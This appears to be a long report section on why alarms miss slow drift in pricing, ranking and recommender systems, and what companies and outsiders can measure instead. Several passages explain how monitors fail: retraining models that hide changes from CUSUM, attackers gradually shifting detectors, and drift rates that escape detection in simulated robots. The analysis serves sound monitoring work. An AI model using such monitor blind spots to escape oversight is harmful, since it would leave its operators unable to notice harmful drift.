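Results on nearby days are seldom independent. A rainy spell or a rival's sale can depress a shop's takings for a week, so seven bad days may carry little more information than two. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5 and fades steadily over longer gaps, the standard error of a long average rises by a factor of about √3. The fixed-baseline method then needs about 102 days instead of 71, or about 148 if the correlation is 0.8. An analyst who ignores the correlation will get many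 false alarms and will probably raise the threshold to stop them.

Seasonal changes can look like drift. If takings rise and fall by 2σ around their average over the year, they change by up to 0.034σ a day in the steepest weeks, more than three times as fast as the drift. Comparing this week with the same week last year removes any seasonal pattern that repeats exactly, and the shop's drift would then reach three standard errors after about 160 days. But Easter moves, competitors open and close, and a growing shop has no closely comparable earlier year.

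Standard methods for detecting changes can perform poorly on live data. Wang and colleagues report that typical algorithms would have a false-positive rate of 99.7% on Meta's servers, where breakdowns, maintenance and bursts of traffic cause changes that last from seconds to hours.

### Baselines that move with the change

These delays assume that the shop compares its takings with a fixed baseline. If it instead compares each week with the average of the previous four weeks, the midpoints of the two periods are 17.5 days apart, so the expected gap is always $175, with a standard error of about $420. The expected gap is still $175 after a year, when the shop is losing $3,650 a day. With this rolling baseline, it never reaches three standard errors unless the drift is faster than about 0.07σ, or $72, a day. A fixed baseline would still reveal a slower drift, but it would take longer. Attackers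 exploit a similar weakness when they gradually shift a detector that learns from recent data.

Charts of day-to-day changes are even less useful. The shop's takings fall by an average of $10 a day, but the noise in each daily change is about $1,400 because it combines the noise of two days. Cao and colleagues plotted simulated readings from an aircraft engine that was wearing out. The trend was clear in the readings but almost invisible in the changes between them.

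Frequent retraining can also hide a change from a monitor that tracks a model's prediction errors. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) simulated sudden changes and used CUSUM to monitor the errors of a model that kept updating itself. With a threshold of 50, the monitor caught fewer than 1% of the changes. With a threshold of 25, it missed every small change, 8% of the changes that raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, and 96% of those that raised it by 50 points. It missed more of the 50-point changes because the model adapted to them faster.

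The monitor misses a change when the model recovers before the monitor's running sum reaches the alarm threshold. If the error rate jumps by 33 points and the monitor subtracts an allowance of one point, the sum grows by an average of 0.32 per prediction and needs about 156 predictions to reach a threshold of 50. If the model recovers after 100 predictions, the sum reaches only about 32 before it starts to fall. A threshold of 8 caught most of the changes above 15 points but produced too many false alarms once the researchers added noise.

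Minato and colleagues tested only sudden changes, so their miss rates do not apply to slow drift. Their model was also regaining accuracy, as its owner would want, but a ranking model can predict clicks accurately while readers grow less satisfied.

### What A/B tests leave out

An A/B test measures the difference between two versions, so a change that affects both equally cancels out. Suppose a news site tests a new typeface on half of its readers for two months. The same ranking model chooses the stories for both halves, and it is drifting towards stories that readers regret opening. Satisfaction falls from 100 to 95 in both groups. The test correctly shows that the typeface made no difference, but nobody will notice the five-point drop unless they also compare the results with those from before the test.

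Small losses can also pass one test after another. If a company's tests detect only losses above 0.5%, it will approve a new version that loses 0.3%. After twenty such launches,

0.997²⁰ ≈ 0.942

so the company has lost about 5.8%, more than eleven times the loss that would have stopped any single launch.

In real tests, noise blurs this limit. If the standard error is 0.25% and the company rejects any version with a measured loss above 0.5%, about one in five of these versions will exceed the limit by chance. The company would stop about four of the twenty, and the other sixteen would together cause a 4.7% loss. Catching smaller losses takes many more users, because the number needed grows with the square of the precision. To detect losses of 0.05% as reliably as it now detects losses of 0.5%, the company would need 100 times as many.

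Among twenty unrelated launches, some would probably produce gains that offset some of the losses. Losses accumulate when the launches have something in common, for instance when the company approves each one because it raises clicks and each one slightly lowers satisfaction.

Meta has measured this kind of accumulation in its use of processing power. About 800 changes a year make software on one of its platforms use more of it. About a tenth of these changes increase use by only 0.005% to 0.01%, but Wang and colleagues estimate that, if left uncorrected, those small increases would together have wasted around 4,000 servers. Meta built one system that can detect increases of 0.01% by testing software before release, and another that can detect increases of 0.005% by monitoring software in use.

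The quality of a feed is much harder to measure this precisely. When Meta's engineers test software, they can replay the same recorded requests on the old and new versions, repeat the test on many nearly identical machines, and measure each small part of a program separately. But they can't repeat a person's first viewing of a feed, and they can't measure satisfaction as directly as they measure processing power.

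### Averages and proxies that look healthy

An average can rise while some people lose a great deal. If a new price formula makes 95% of customers 1% better off and the other 5% of customers 10% worse off, the average gain is 0.45%.

Separate charts for each group would show the loss, but if the noise comes from differences between individual customers, the average for a group of 5% is about 4.5 times as noisy as the average for everyone. The company would also have to guess whether to group customers by age, region, device, spending or some combination, and each extra chart would add false alarms.

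Sometimes the dashboard shows the same proxy that the system is maximising. At the news site that kept adding provocative stories, an alarm for falling clicks would never have gone off, and staff would have read the steady rise in clicks as success.

### Other explanations for the same change

Even when people notice a slow change, they often blame something else, as Google's advertisers did. Such explanations are reasonable, because seasons and competitors usually move the figures more in any given week than the drift does.

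A slow change also has more possible causes to check. If a platform changes its ranking 100 times a year, it will usually have made one change or none in the day before a sudden fault. In the 71 days it takes to find the shop's drift, it would make about 19, and events outside the company could also have contributed. If all 19 changes caused the drift together, reversing any one of them would have little visible effect, and engineers might conclude that none was responsible.

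### Simulated robots with drifting sensors

The calculations for the shop assume a known amount of noise and a perfectly steady drift. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, a March 2026 preprint, Hong tested detectors in a less idealized setting, using four simulated robots that had learned to move by trial and error. For each robot, a second neural network had learned to predict the next sensor readings, so that unusually large prediction errors could serve as a warning.

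Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. The first 300 were normal and gave the detectors a fixed baseline. Hong then added an error to the robot's velocity readings that grew by a constant amount at every step. He tried 16 growth rates, from 0.0001 to 0.5 per step, with 80 runs for each condition. One type of detector tested for a rise in the smoothed prediction error, another for a rise in its variance, and a third for individual errors that were extreme relative to the baseline.

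For every robot, the detection rate rose from almost nothing to almost 100% over a narrow range of drift speeds. This threshold depended on the robot and the detector's settings. It was between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step for a robot called HalfCheetah, and between 0.007 and 0.012 for the one-legged Hopper. Larger prediction networks made smaller errors but did not lower the threshold, because their ordinary errors also varied less and the detector compared each error with that variation. Hopper had the most accurate network of the four and the highest threshold.

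Hong describes drift below the threshold as never detected, but the runs ended at most 700 steps after the drift began. At 0.0003 per step, the false readings are off by 0.21 by then. Drift at half that speed would reach the same size after 1,400 steps, and a detector with a fixed baseline might well find it then. The experiments therefore show which speeds escape detection within a limited time, but they don't show that slower drift can stay hidden forever.

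In a second set of experiments, the sensor error swung up and down in a regular cycle, and no detector found it at any intensity. Hong argues that the upward and downward errors cancel out. The errors may also have been too small to detect. At a setting of 0.01, the steady drift reaches 7 by the end of a run, while the cyclical error never exceeds 0.01. Even at the highest setting, the cyclical error peaks at 0.5, which a steady drift of about 0.0007 a step would reach by the end of a run. A fair test would compare steady and cyclical errors of the same size.

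Hopper often fell over before any alarm. At a drift of 0.05 a step, it fell after an average of 25 steps, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data, and none went off. When the drift was much faster, the alarm came first. But Hopper was already unstable, and fell in about half of the runs even with almost no drift. HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant did not show this pattern.

False alarms were a problem here too. Hong found that CUSUM went off in more than 95% of runs that had no drift, because the method assumes that prediction errors vary around a constant level, and these did not. For a robot called Walker2d, the other detectors gave false alarms in 12% to 44% of runs.

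Detection depends on the size of the drift relative to the noise, so a more accurate model is not automatically easier to monitor. This is the finding most likely to apply to ranking and pricing. Hong's thresholds do not transfer, because he corrupted the robots' sensors and left their objective alone, whereas a feed can drift even when every sensor works. His detectors also had 300 clean steps to learn from, and a company may have no records from before its drift began.

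A feed also keeps serving posts when it drifts too far. The closest equivalent to Hopper's fall may be a customer leaving for good, which was a concern in Google's internal pricing paper. An alarm based on spending would go off only after such customers had left, and lowering the price then might not bring them back.

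## What a company can measure to find slow drift

The usual alarms miss slow changes mostly because they compare the system with something that changes along with it. To find slow drift, a company needs a comparison that doesn't change. It can keep a group of users on an old version, save an old model or a set of old requests, or ask people to judge quality by a fixed standard.

### Holdouts that skip every launch

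A company can measure the combined effect of its launches by comparing everyone else with a holdout group that receives none of them for months. This can reveal the total of, say, twenty losses that were each too small for an A/B test to detect.

The group has to be large. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, use a common rule that an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. If the holdout is a small fraction of all users, the standard error is about σ ÷ √n, where σ is the standard deviation between users and n is the number of people in the holdout. The company therefore needs

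n = (2.8 × σ ÷ smallest effect of interest)²

On an invented video service, people watch an average of 20 hours a month, with a standard deviation of 40 hours because a few watch far more than the rest. A cumulative effect of 1% is 0.2 hours, so

n = (2.8 × 40 ÷ 0.2)² = 313,600

On a service with 50 million users, the smaller group would need about 0.6% of them to detect the 1% effect. Detecting a single launch's effect of 0.1% would take 100 times as many people, which is impossible because the smaller group can't contain more than half of all users. A service with 500,000 users could not reliably detect even the 1% effect. With users split equally, which is the best design, the smallest effect it could reliably detect is about 1.6%.

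Facebook has kept 0.5% of its users almost entirely free of advertisements since 2013. In March 2022, the surveyed users who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on the site than those who did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, most of whom worked for Meta at the time, also asked 53,166 users whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a sum of money, which some of them would actually receive. The median amount users required was $31.95 in the group without advertisements and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The groups therefore differed in time spent but not measurably in how much they valued the site.

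However, the survey could reliably detect only a difference of about 10%, and detecting 1% would have taken roughly 100 times as many answers. It also covered only people who still used Facebook, so it missed anyone the advertisements had driven away. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) discusses this problem and a similar one with sites that recognise people by cookies, small files stored in the browser. Someone who deletes the file may be put in the other group when they return. A service with user accounts can largely avoid both problems by counting everyone it originally assigned, including those who have left.

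*SQR* (2018), a paper on how to run online experiments, reports that companies usually leave holdouts running for a long time and then end them without learning anything. It advises starting a holdout only with a clear objective. A company looking for drift could write down in advance the question it wants the holdout to answer, such as whether satisfaction has fallen by more than 1% since January.

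### What happens to the old version

A frozen film recommender has no data on this year's films, so it will fall behind the current version even if none of the launches since then improved the system. Engineers can retrain the old version on fresh data, but most of that data comes from people using the new version, so the old one starts to change too. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, lists this among the unsolved problems and reports that many long experiments compare versions that are still changing.

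A company with enough users could keep two holdout groups, one served by the frozen model and one by the old program, retrained regularly. The gap between the current system and the retrained old program would mostly reflect the launches. The gap between the two holdouts would reflect retraining, including the benefit of having data on new films.

It could also start a new holdout every six months, before the old version has decayed much. But a holdout that restarts is a rolling baseline. If the launches of each half-year cost 0.4%, a holdout of the size calculated above would find a loss of about 1.1 standard errors each time, which looks like noise. The remedy is to multiply the results together. After three years,

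0.996⁶ ≈ 0.976

or a total loss of 2.4%. The standard error of the total has grown by only √6, so the loss is now about 2.7 standard errors and hard to dismiss.

Holdouts also deny people improvements. On the invented service, if a year's launches made the service 5% more valuable to each user, withholding them from 0.6% of users would reduce the total value by only about 0.03%, but each of the 313,600 people held out would miss the full 5%. The objection is most serious when the launches protect users. Facebook's "minimal integrity holdout" gave a random group a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote low-quality posts. After one month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active, according to Sigerson and colleagues.

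Without the holdout, Facebook might have concluded from the first month that its quality terms were reducing activity. The holdout also left the users in it with more clickbait for two years. A company can give security and safety repairs to everyone, though it then has no holdout for measuring their long-term effect. It can also limit how long any one person stays in a holdout, but if an effect takes two years to appear, rotating people quickly will miss it.

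### A small group inside a large system

Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, raise a more technical objection from their work at Roblox, a gaming platform. During a small test, creators still make content for the main version, whose users also supply most of the training data. The researchers define the resulting bias as

bias = effect measured in the test − effect of giving the new version to everyone

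One of their examples is a new format for thumbnails, the small pictures that advertise each item. It made no clear difference in tests on two groups of users, but the company measured an improvement after each launch. Creators may have redesigned their thumbnails for the new format, and the recommender may then have promoted the ones that did well. Changes to the ranking objective also showed small gains in tests and larger ones after launch. Zheng and Zhao give no figures for any case and do not explain how they measured the later gains, so other changes at the time may account for some of the difference.

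In a holdout the proportions are reversed, because only a few people have the old version. If Facebook had kept some users on the formula it used before 2018, they would still have seen posts that publishers wrote for the new one. Both groups would have received angrier posts, so the comparison would have missed that part of the drift. The old model would also have learned mostly from people using the new feed, which could have made it perform worse than it did when everyone used it. Both errors would have made the new formula look better than it was, so in a case like this, a holdout that shows a loss is stronger evidence than one that shows none.

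Zheng and Zhao's most thorough remedy is to give each version half of the traffic and train it only on its own users' data, which they say can be prohibitively expensive. A cheaper check is to launch in stages and compare the results. If a version gains 0.5% with a twentieth of the users and 1% with half of them, the effect of a full launch is probably larger still. Neither method fully measures how publishers respond, which requires comparing whole countries or markets.

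### What users have learned

Some drift is a change in the users, and it can outlast its cause. For example, users can learn to ignore advertisements, which Google's auction formula takes into account. An ordinary A/B test cannot isolate this kind of drift. If one group sees more advertisements than the other, its clicks differ both because it has more to click on today and because its members have learned to respond to advertisements differently, and the first effect is usually much bigger.

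Google's solution, which Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe, is to end the experiment by treating both groups alike. The study has three stages:

1. Both groups get the same advertisements, to check that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group gets the new treatment and the other the old.
3. Both groups get the same advertisements again, and any remaining difference in their behaviour comes from what they experienced in stage 2.

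Suppose a company shows one group of users extra advertisements, and on the first day that group clicks 5% more than a control group. Three months later, when both groups see identical pages, the group that had the extra advertisements clicks 8% less. The lasting effect of the extra advertisements is then to multiply clicks by about 1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966, a loss of 3.4% from a change the company would have approved after a short test.

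This method can measure the effect only after the treatment has ended. Google therefore added another group that also gets the new treatment, but whose members change every day. They come from a large pool of people who otherwise see the old version, so they have almost no experience of the new one. Each day, this group and the long-term group see the same advertisements, and the difference in their behaviour shows what the long-term group has learned so far. For ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

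Such curves show how much a short test can miss. On social media, the experts at the workshop said, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes around a month to reach half of its final size. If the rest of the curve is exponential,

share of the final effect after t days = 1 − 0.5^(t/30)

which is 28% after two weeks and 88% after three months.

Google found strong effects of this kind on smartphones and cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and colleagues, 2015) reports that this was good for users and for the business, and traces users' learning to the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked, including the pages the ads linked to. In 2011 Google had also begun to count each ad's long-term effect in its auction, which is probably the origin of the "blindness" cost in its scoring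 formula.

Each study takes months and yields a single data point, so Google had few data points for building a model to predict long-term effects. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on experiments at Microsoft, proposes another way to estimate learning, but other changes over time, such as the seasons, can more easily distort its estimates. Hohnhold and colleagues also point out that an experiment that divides users cannot measure how advertisers react, a gap that worried Google's own pricing staff three years later.

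The method only tests changes that somebody has already thought to test. To look for unsuspected drift, a company could use the method's last stage at the end of a holdout. It would move the held-out users to the current version and keep comparing them with everyone else for a few weeks. If they click, watch or complain differently on identical pages, the launches have changed how people behave.

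### When a short test can stand in for a long one

Large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and most last two weeks or less. They can't run each one for a year, so they use short-term measurements, called surrogates, that they expect to predict the long-term result. Often the surrogate is the early value of the same measurement.

Short experiments usually lead to the same decision as longer ones. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix in which the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Experimenters at Microsoft could not find any case in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Most of the workshop's experts thought such reversals were rare, and suspected that the published literature exaggerates how common they are because they make interesting papers.

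But the named exceptions are changes to content quality, aggressive efforts to make money from game players, and some pricing experiments. The documented cases of slow drift occurred in similar areas. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the holdout after three months. In a long experiment with advertisements on the music service Pandora, some effects more than doubled between two months and one year, so even two months is a short time for measuring such effects.

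The record of agreement is also selective, because teams tend to stop experiments early when the effects are large, especially when they are bad. And a surrogate can fail once staff start to aim at it. In one expert's example, a company finds that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60.

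Sigerson and colleagues reply that even a few long experiments are valuable for checking whether a surrogate still works. Those experiments should include the kinds of change the surrogate is used to evaluate, because a surrogate learned from notification changes may be misleading when staff apply it to ranking. The paper does not cover how to measure the combined effect of many launches, which matters most for drift.

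### Frozen models and saved requests

A company can also compare versions of its system without showing the old one to anybody. It saves a copy of the model and a few thousand complete requests, each with the user's history and all the items that were available. Later it runs old and new requests through old and new models. On the news site with the provocative stories, the share of such stories among the top ten might come out like this:

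| | Requests from January | Requests from December |
|---|---|---|
| January's model | 20% | 24% |
| December's model | 28% | 33% |

The share has risen by 13 points, from 20% to 33%. Running the new model on the same January requests raises it by 8 points. Running the old model on the new supply of stories raises it by 4, and the remaining point comes from the two changes together. A chart of the live site would show only the total rise, and staff could attribute all of it to the news.

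Both models get identical requests, so ordinary variation in readers and news has little effect on the comparison. The test can immediately reveal a difference of one point a month, which would take a long time to detect from readers' behaviour. It needs only storage and computing time, and it doesn't make any user's experience worse.

Replaying saved requests through the old model shows what it would have chosen, but not how people would have responded. The company also has to decide what to count, and a team that counts only provocative stories will miss a drift towards dull ones. Saved requests become outdated, so the company has to add new ones while keeping the old, and it will lose some when users delete their accounts. If the engineers who tune the ranking can see the saved requests, they may end up tuning the system to do well on them, and a manager who wanted to hide a change could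 do this deliberately.

### Asking people

None of these comparisons helps if the company measures only clicks. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) criticises the usual practice, in which designers choose the behaviours to count and users have little other say in the evaluation. Alternatives in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) include asking users for their preferences, surveying them, and using quality indicators that they select themselves.

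Surveys would have revealed the falling satisfaction at the news site while clicks were still rising, and in 2018 Facebook did learn from surveys that its users thought their feeds were getting worse. But small declines are hard to detect without many answers. If 2,000 people answer each month and 70% say they are satisfied, a company can reliably detect a fall of about 4 percentage points by comparing this month with a fixed month in the past. Detecting a fall of 1 point takes about 33,000 answers in each of the two months. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't, and the surveys don't reach people who have already left.

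A company can have paid raters judge many items of its choosing under written guidelines. Raters can tell whether a search result is relevant, but not whether a particular reader was glad to have read it. Their standards may also shift. The company could detect this by mixing some old items into every batch, because any change in the scores of unchanged items must come from the raters.

Surveys and ratings stop being an independent check if the company trains the system to maximise them. Predicted survey answers may be a better objective than predicted clicks, but the company then needs a different set of answers to check the system.

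### An AI judge at Target

Human rating is too slow and expensive for a catalogue of thousands of products that changes every day, so companies have begun to use language models as judges. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which has run for over six months at Target, an American retailer. Every four hours, the system samples products, favouring popular ones but including some that few people view. It sends the recommendations for each product to OpenAI's o3, which scores them from 1 to 10 for how well they fit. A score of 3 or less raises an alert, the system prompts the model again for the likely cause, and staff review the results.

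Alerts from the system have led engineers to two confirmed faults. In one case, the alerts clustered among rarely viewed products in a few categories, and engineers traced them to an error in the statistics of one step of the recommender. So few shoppers saw those products that the fault could easily have gone unnoticed in the overall figures for clicks and sales.

The other fault was in product bundles. When the recommender ran out of good matches, it filled the remaining places with poor ones, so a children's board book appeared with an adult horror novel. For 99 products, the judge flagged 41.6% of the live system's recommendations and 9.8% of an improved system's. The improved system made about 3.5 recommendations per product instead of 10, so some of the gain probably came from leaving places empty.

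Nesen and colleagues do not report when either fault began, and they have not yet measured the system's detection delay. There is also no sign that the faults grew slowly. Target has added a check for gradual drift, which compares the average score over the last 7 days with the average over the last 30 and warns if it has dropped by one point. Like other rolling baselines, the 30-day average falls along with the score, so the check can miss a slow decline. The midpoints of the two periods are 11.5 days apart, so a steady decline must reach about 0.087 points a day, or 2.6 points a month, to trigger the warning. At 0.03 points a day, the score would fall from 5.5 to 2.5 in 100 days while the gap between the two averages stayed at about 0.35.

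The system also warns if the share of flagged recommendations rises by 10 points between the same periods, so the share must rise by about 26 points a month to trigger the warning. Staff might notice the growing number of individual alerts before then. MOSS stores its scores permanently, so it would be easy to add a comparison of each week with the first month of operation, which would catch most of the drift these warnings miss.

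### Whether the judges drift too

An AI judge can change for reasons unrelated to the products. Nesen and colleagues worry that the supplier of a language model could alter it without notice, and their own tests show how much the model can matter. When they gave GPT-5 instructions they had reworded to suit o3, another OpenAI model, the chance of scoring a bad recommendation below a good one fell from about 84% to 53%, little better than guessing.

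Even o3 is an imperfect judge. Measured against human reviewers' judgments, it caught 58% of the bad recommendations with the instructions now in use, and 53% of its alerts were correct. It caught 75% with an earlier set of instructions, but Target preferred the newer set partly because it produced fewer alerts for staff to review. The switch would have lowered the alert rate even if the recommendations had stayed the same, so anyone reading the long-term chart needs to know when it happened. To detect changes in the judge, the researchers recommend regularly rescoring a fixed set of examples.

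Netflix checks its judges against people. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe judges that assess the short messages telling viewers why they might like a title. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 messages, and the majority verdict counts as correct. The sample includes messages that the judges rejected, which matters because otherwise nobody would find out what they were wrongly throwing away. A judge passes if

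judge's agreement with the majority ≥ raters' average agreement − 2 × raters' standard deviation

If three raters agree with the majority 94%, 90% and 86% of the time, the average is 90%, the standard deviation is 4 points and the limit is 82%. The company applies the same test separately to new titles, where it expects problems to appear first.

The judges stayed within the limit every week of a five-week trial. That is reassuring about sudden failures but provides little evidence about slow ones, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence about changes over years. The limit is also loose. In the example, a judge that began at 91% could lose 9 points before the alarm, and more in weeks when the raters disagree more. Loosening the limit in those weeks is sensible, but also comparing the judge with a fixed baseline from its first month would show a gradual decline inside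 the limit.

Some drift would not affect the agreement between human raters and judges. When Netflix's reviewers find a recurring problem, its experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the judges follow. If each revision made the standard slightly more lenient, the raters and judges would both become more lenient and continue to agree. Netflix could measure how much the standard had changed by rating a few hundred old messages again under both the old and the new guidelines.

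### Breaking the figures down

A company needs separate figures for different kinds of item, as the fault among Target's rarely viewed products shows, and for different sellers and groups of users. Facebook's engineers could see the surge in misinformation in 2021 because they separately counted views of posts from repeat offenders. Michael Smith's false plays stood out only when someone added up the plays across all his songs.

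Dividing users into groups makes the estimates less precise. In the video service's holdout of 313,600 people, a group that makes up 5% has 15,680 members, and the smallest effect the company can reliably detect in it is about 4.5%, compared with 1% for the whole holdout. If the company checks 20 such groups at the usual 5% level of significance, it should expect one false alarm on average each time. Making the test strict enough to avoid this raises the smallest detectable effect to about 6.2%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also lost precision when they divided their survey by country. The company should therefore choose a few groups in advance, such as new users, children or people who have turned on a filter, and treat anything it finds in other groups as a reason for a new test.

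Breakdowns by seller are easier, because the company has a complete record of what it showed. It can calculate exactly what share of the top places went to its own products, to advertisers, or to sellers who joined in the past year, and compare those shares with the shares on a fixed date. Researchers call this provider exposure. A change doesn't prove a fault, since some sellers improve and others close, but running the saved requests through the old model can show how much of the change came from the ranking.

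### Budgets for cumulative change

Finding a loss is of little use if each team can say its own launch was too small to matter. A cumulative budget limits the combined effect of all launches. A company might decide that a year's launches together may not lower surveyed satisfaction by more than 1% or raise the average cost per click by more than 2%, compared with their levels on a fixed date. Each launch uses up part of the budget, and when it runs out, staff must find an offsetting improvement or ask for an explicit decision to exceed it. Google's holistic pricing project worked in much the same way.

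A company can track total drift by adding up the results of its A/B tests, but the total becomes less precise with each test added. If each test has a standard error of 0.25%, the total for 100 launches has a standard error of 2.5%, which is too large to enforce a 1% limit on drift.

The total is also biased upward for whatever metric the company uses to decide which versions to launch. If a company tests 100 new versions that have no effect on clicks, about half will show a gain by chance. If those gains average 0.2% and the company launches all 50 versions, the total will show a gain of about 10% that does not exist. A holdout measures the real total directly and with a much smaller error, so the company should use it for the final figure and use the individual tests to decide which launches to examine first.

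A company also needs to measure changes that nobody registers as launches. A model that retrains every night can change substantially in a year without a recorded launch, and so can a weight that a manager adjusts by hand. A holdout on a frozen model can detect both kinds of change, as long as the people whose bonuses depend on the results cannot reset its start date.

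## What outsiders can detect

Drivers, shoppers and readers are usually in the position of Google's advertisers, who could see a change but not its cause. They cannot set up a holdout or run old requests through a saved model. They have to obtain a record of what the system did at different times, then work out how much of the change came from the system.

### Uber's share of the fare

For years, Uber's British drivers knew how much of each fare the company kept, because it took a fixed 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 Uber announced dynamic pricing in London, and by summer it had extended it across the UK. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip. Uber stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid and barred them from asking passengers about it.

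*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses data obtained through data protection law, which gives people in the UK and the EU a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested the data for 258 drivers who volunteered. Uber's replies covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 but did not include a number linking each payment to its trip, so the researchers matched the two by time.

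After the switch, Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, but the median rose from 25% to 29%. Uber kept more than half of some fares and lost money on others. It took the highest percentage on the most expensive trips, which an average can hide. For example, if Uber keeps £1 of a £10 fare and £16 of a £40 fare, its cuts are 10% and 40%, which average 25% counting each trip equally. Uber has kept £17 of the £50 total, or 34%, instead of the £12.50 it would have kept under the old rule.

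Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept after paying the driver rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of trips. They do not mention adjusting for inflation, so general price rises may account for part of the increase.

An Uber spokesman had already responded to press reports of cuts as high as 47%, saying that such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that Uber's share had been stable for many years. The researchers' average supports him, but it does not rule out the shift towards larger cuts on expensive trips. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers a weekly average of its share, but it still does not show them the figure for each trip.

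A change in Uber's cut is much better evidence of a change in the system than a change in drivers' pay, because Uber sets its own cut. Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and counting time spent waiting for work, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, a drop of 14%. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. But demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed, and Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay.

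The researchers also tested how well a model trained on one year's trips could predict the next year's pay. On their scale, 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, and one trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. The scores suggest a single break followed by a stable new system, whereas slow drift would make the predictions a little worse each year.

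Other results in the same table are hard to explain if dynamic pricing had made all the old patterns useless. A model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023 data, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024 data. Uber changed the contents of some data fields in February 2022, which may have contributed to the failures. The pandemic also upset the predictions, so outsiders can tell from a bad score that something changed, but they can't tell what it was.

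The change in the data fields also left a gap. For a year, the passenger-fare field no longer matched what passengers had paid, so the researchers have no figures for Uber's cut in the year just before dynamic pricing. They could still detect the switch because they knew the old rate and the date of the change. When outsiders are looking for slow drift, a field whose definition changes partway through the record could hide a movement of several percentage points or make one appear where there was none.

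Pooled records could reveal slow drift if they were consistent. Suppose researchers calculated Uber's share of the same drivers' fares every month, and the figure normally varied by 0.5 percentage points. Under the fixed-baseline formula used for the shop's takings, a rise of 0.05 points a month would take about 15 months to detect. Following the same drivers would also reduce the bias from who volunteers. The 258 in the study were a small fraction of Uber's 100,000 or so UK drivers, and people with grievances may be more likely to sign up.

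*FairFare* (2025) collected American drivers' records to support campaigns for new legislation. Across 76,625 rides by 45 drivers between 2017 and 2024, passengers paid an average of $24.71, and the average fee was $7.44, or 30% of that. A single average for eight years cannot show a trend, and splitting the record into periods is difficult because Uber does not publish when it changed its pricing in each region. Old records still have an advantage over any new test because they already exist when somebody becomes suspicious.

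### Instacart's prices on one afternoon

Shoppers can also compare prices with each other. In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, tested the American grocery delivery service Instacart. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) reports that 437 shoppers in four cities added the same items from the same store to their carts at the same time. The investigators ran five tests and compared screenshots of the prices (Gardner and Gedye, *Same Cart Different Price*, 2026).

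TechSpot's *Instacart's algorithm is quietly charging people different prices for the same groceries* reports that the price of an identical item differed by as much as 23% between volunteer shoppers. The investigators found price tests at several large chains, including Kroger, Costco and Target. A sale, a shortage or a rise in wholesale costs could not explain the differences, because it should have affected everyone in the same store at the same moment. In effect, the volunteers had reconstructed an A/B test from the prices they were shown.

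Instacart told CBS (2025) that the price tests on its app were not dynamic pricing because prices never changed in real time. It also said that ten retailers ran the tests and that shops had long tested prices in their physical stores. Even if all of this is true, two shoppers could still see different prices for the same item, since each shopper's price can stay fixed over time.

Two screenshots showing different prices are easy to understand and hard to dispute. The investigators published their report on 9 December 2025. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025), members of Congress took up the matter, and the company faced an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that Instacart announced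 the end of the programme on 22 December. The response took 13 days, whereas Facebook took 32 months to stop rewarding angry reactions.

The investigation does not show that groceries on Instacart had become more expensive. *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows* (Lozo, 2025) repeats the estimate that Instacart's pricing could cost shoppers an extra $1,200 a year. That estimate would apply to a household that kept getting the higher prices. If Instacart raised a price for half of its shoppers and lowered it by as much for the rest, the average price would not change.

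A single snapshot cannot detect drift because everyone in it sees the system at the same stage. Suppose half of the shoppers see a box of cereal at $4.00 and half at $4.60, a gap of 15%. A year later the prices are $4.40 and $5.06. Everyone pays 10% more, but volunteers who compared prices on either date would find the same 15% gap. The 2023 audit of Twitter has the same limitation.

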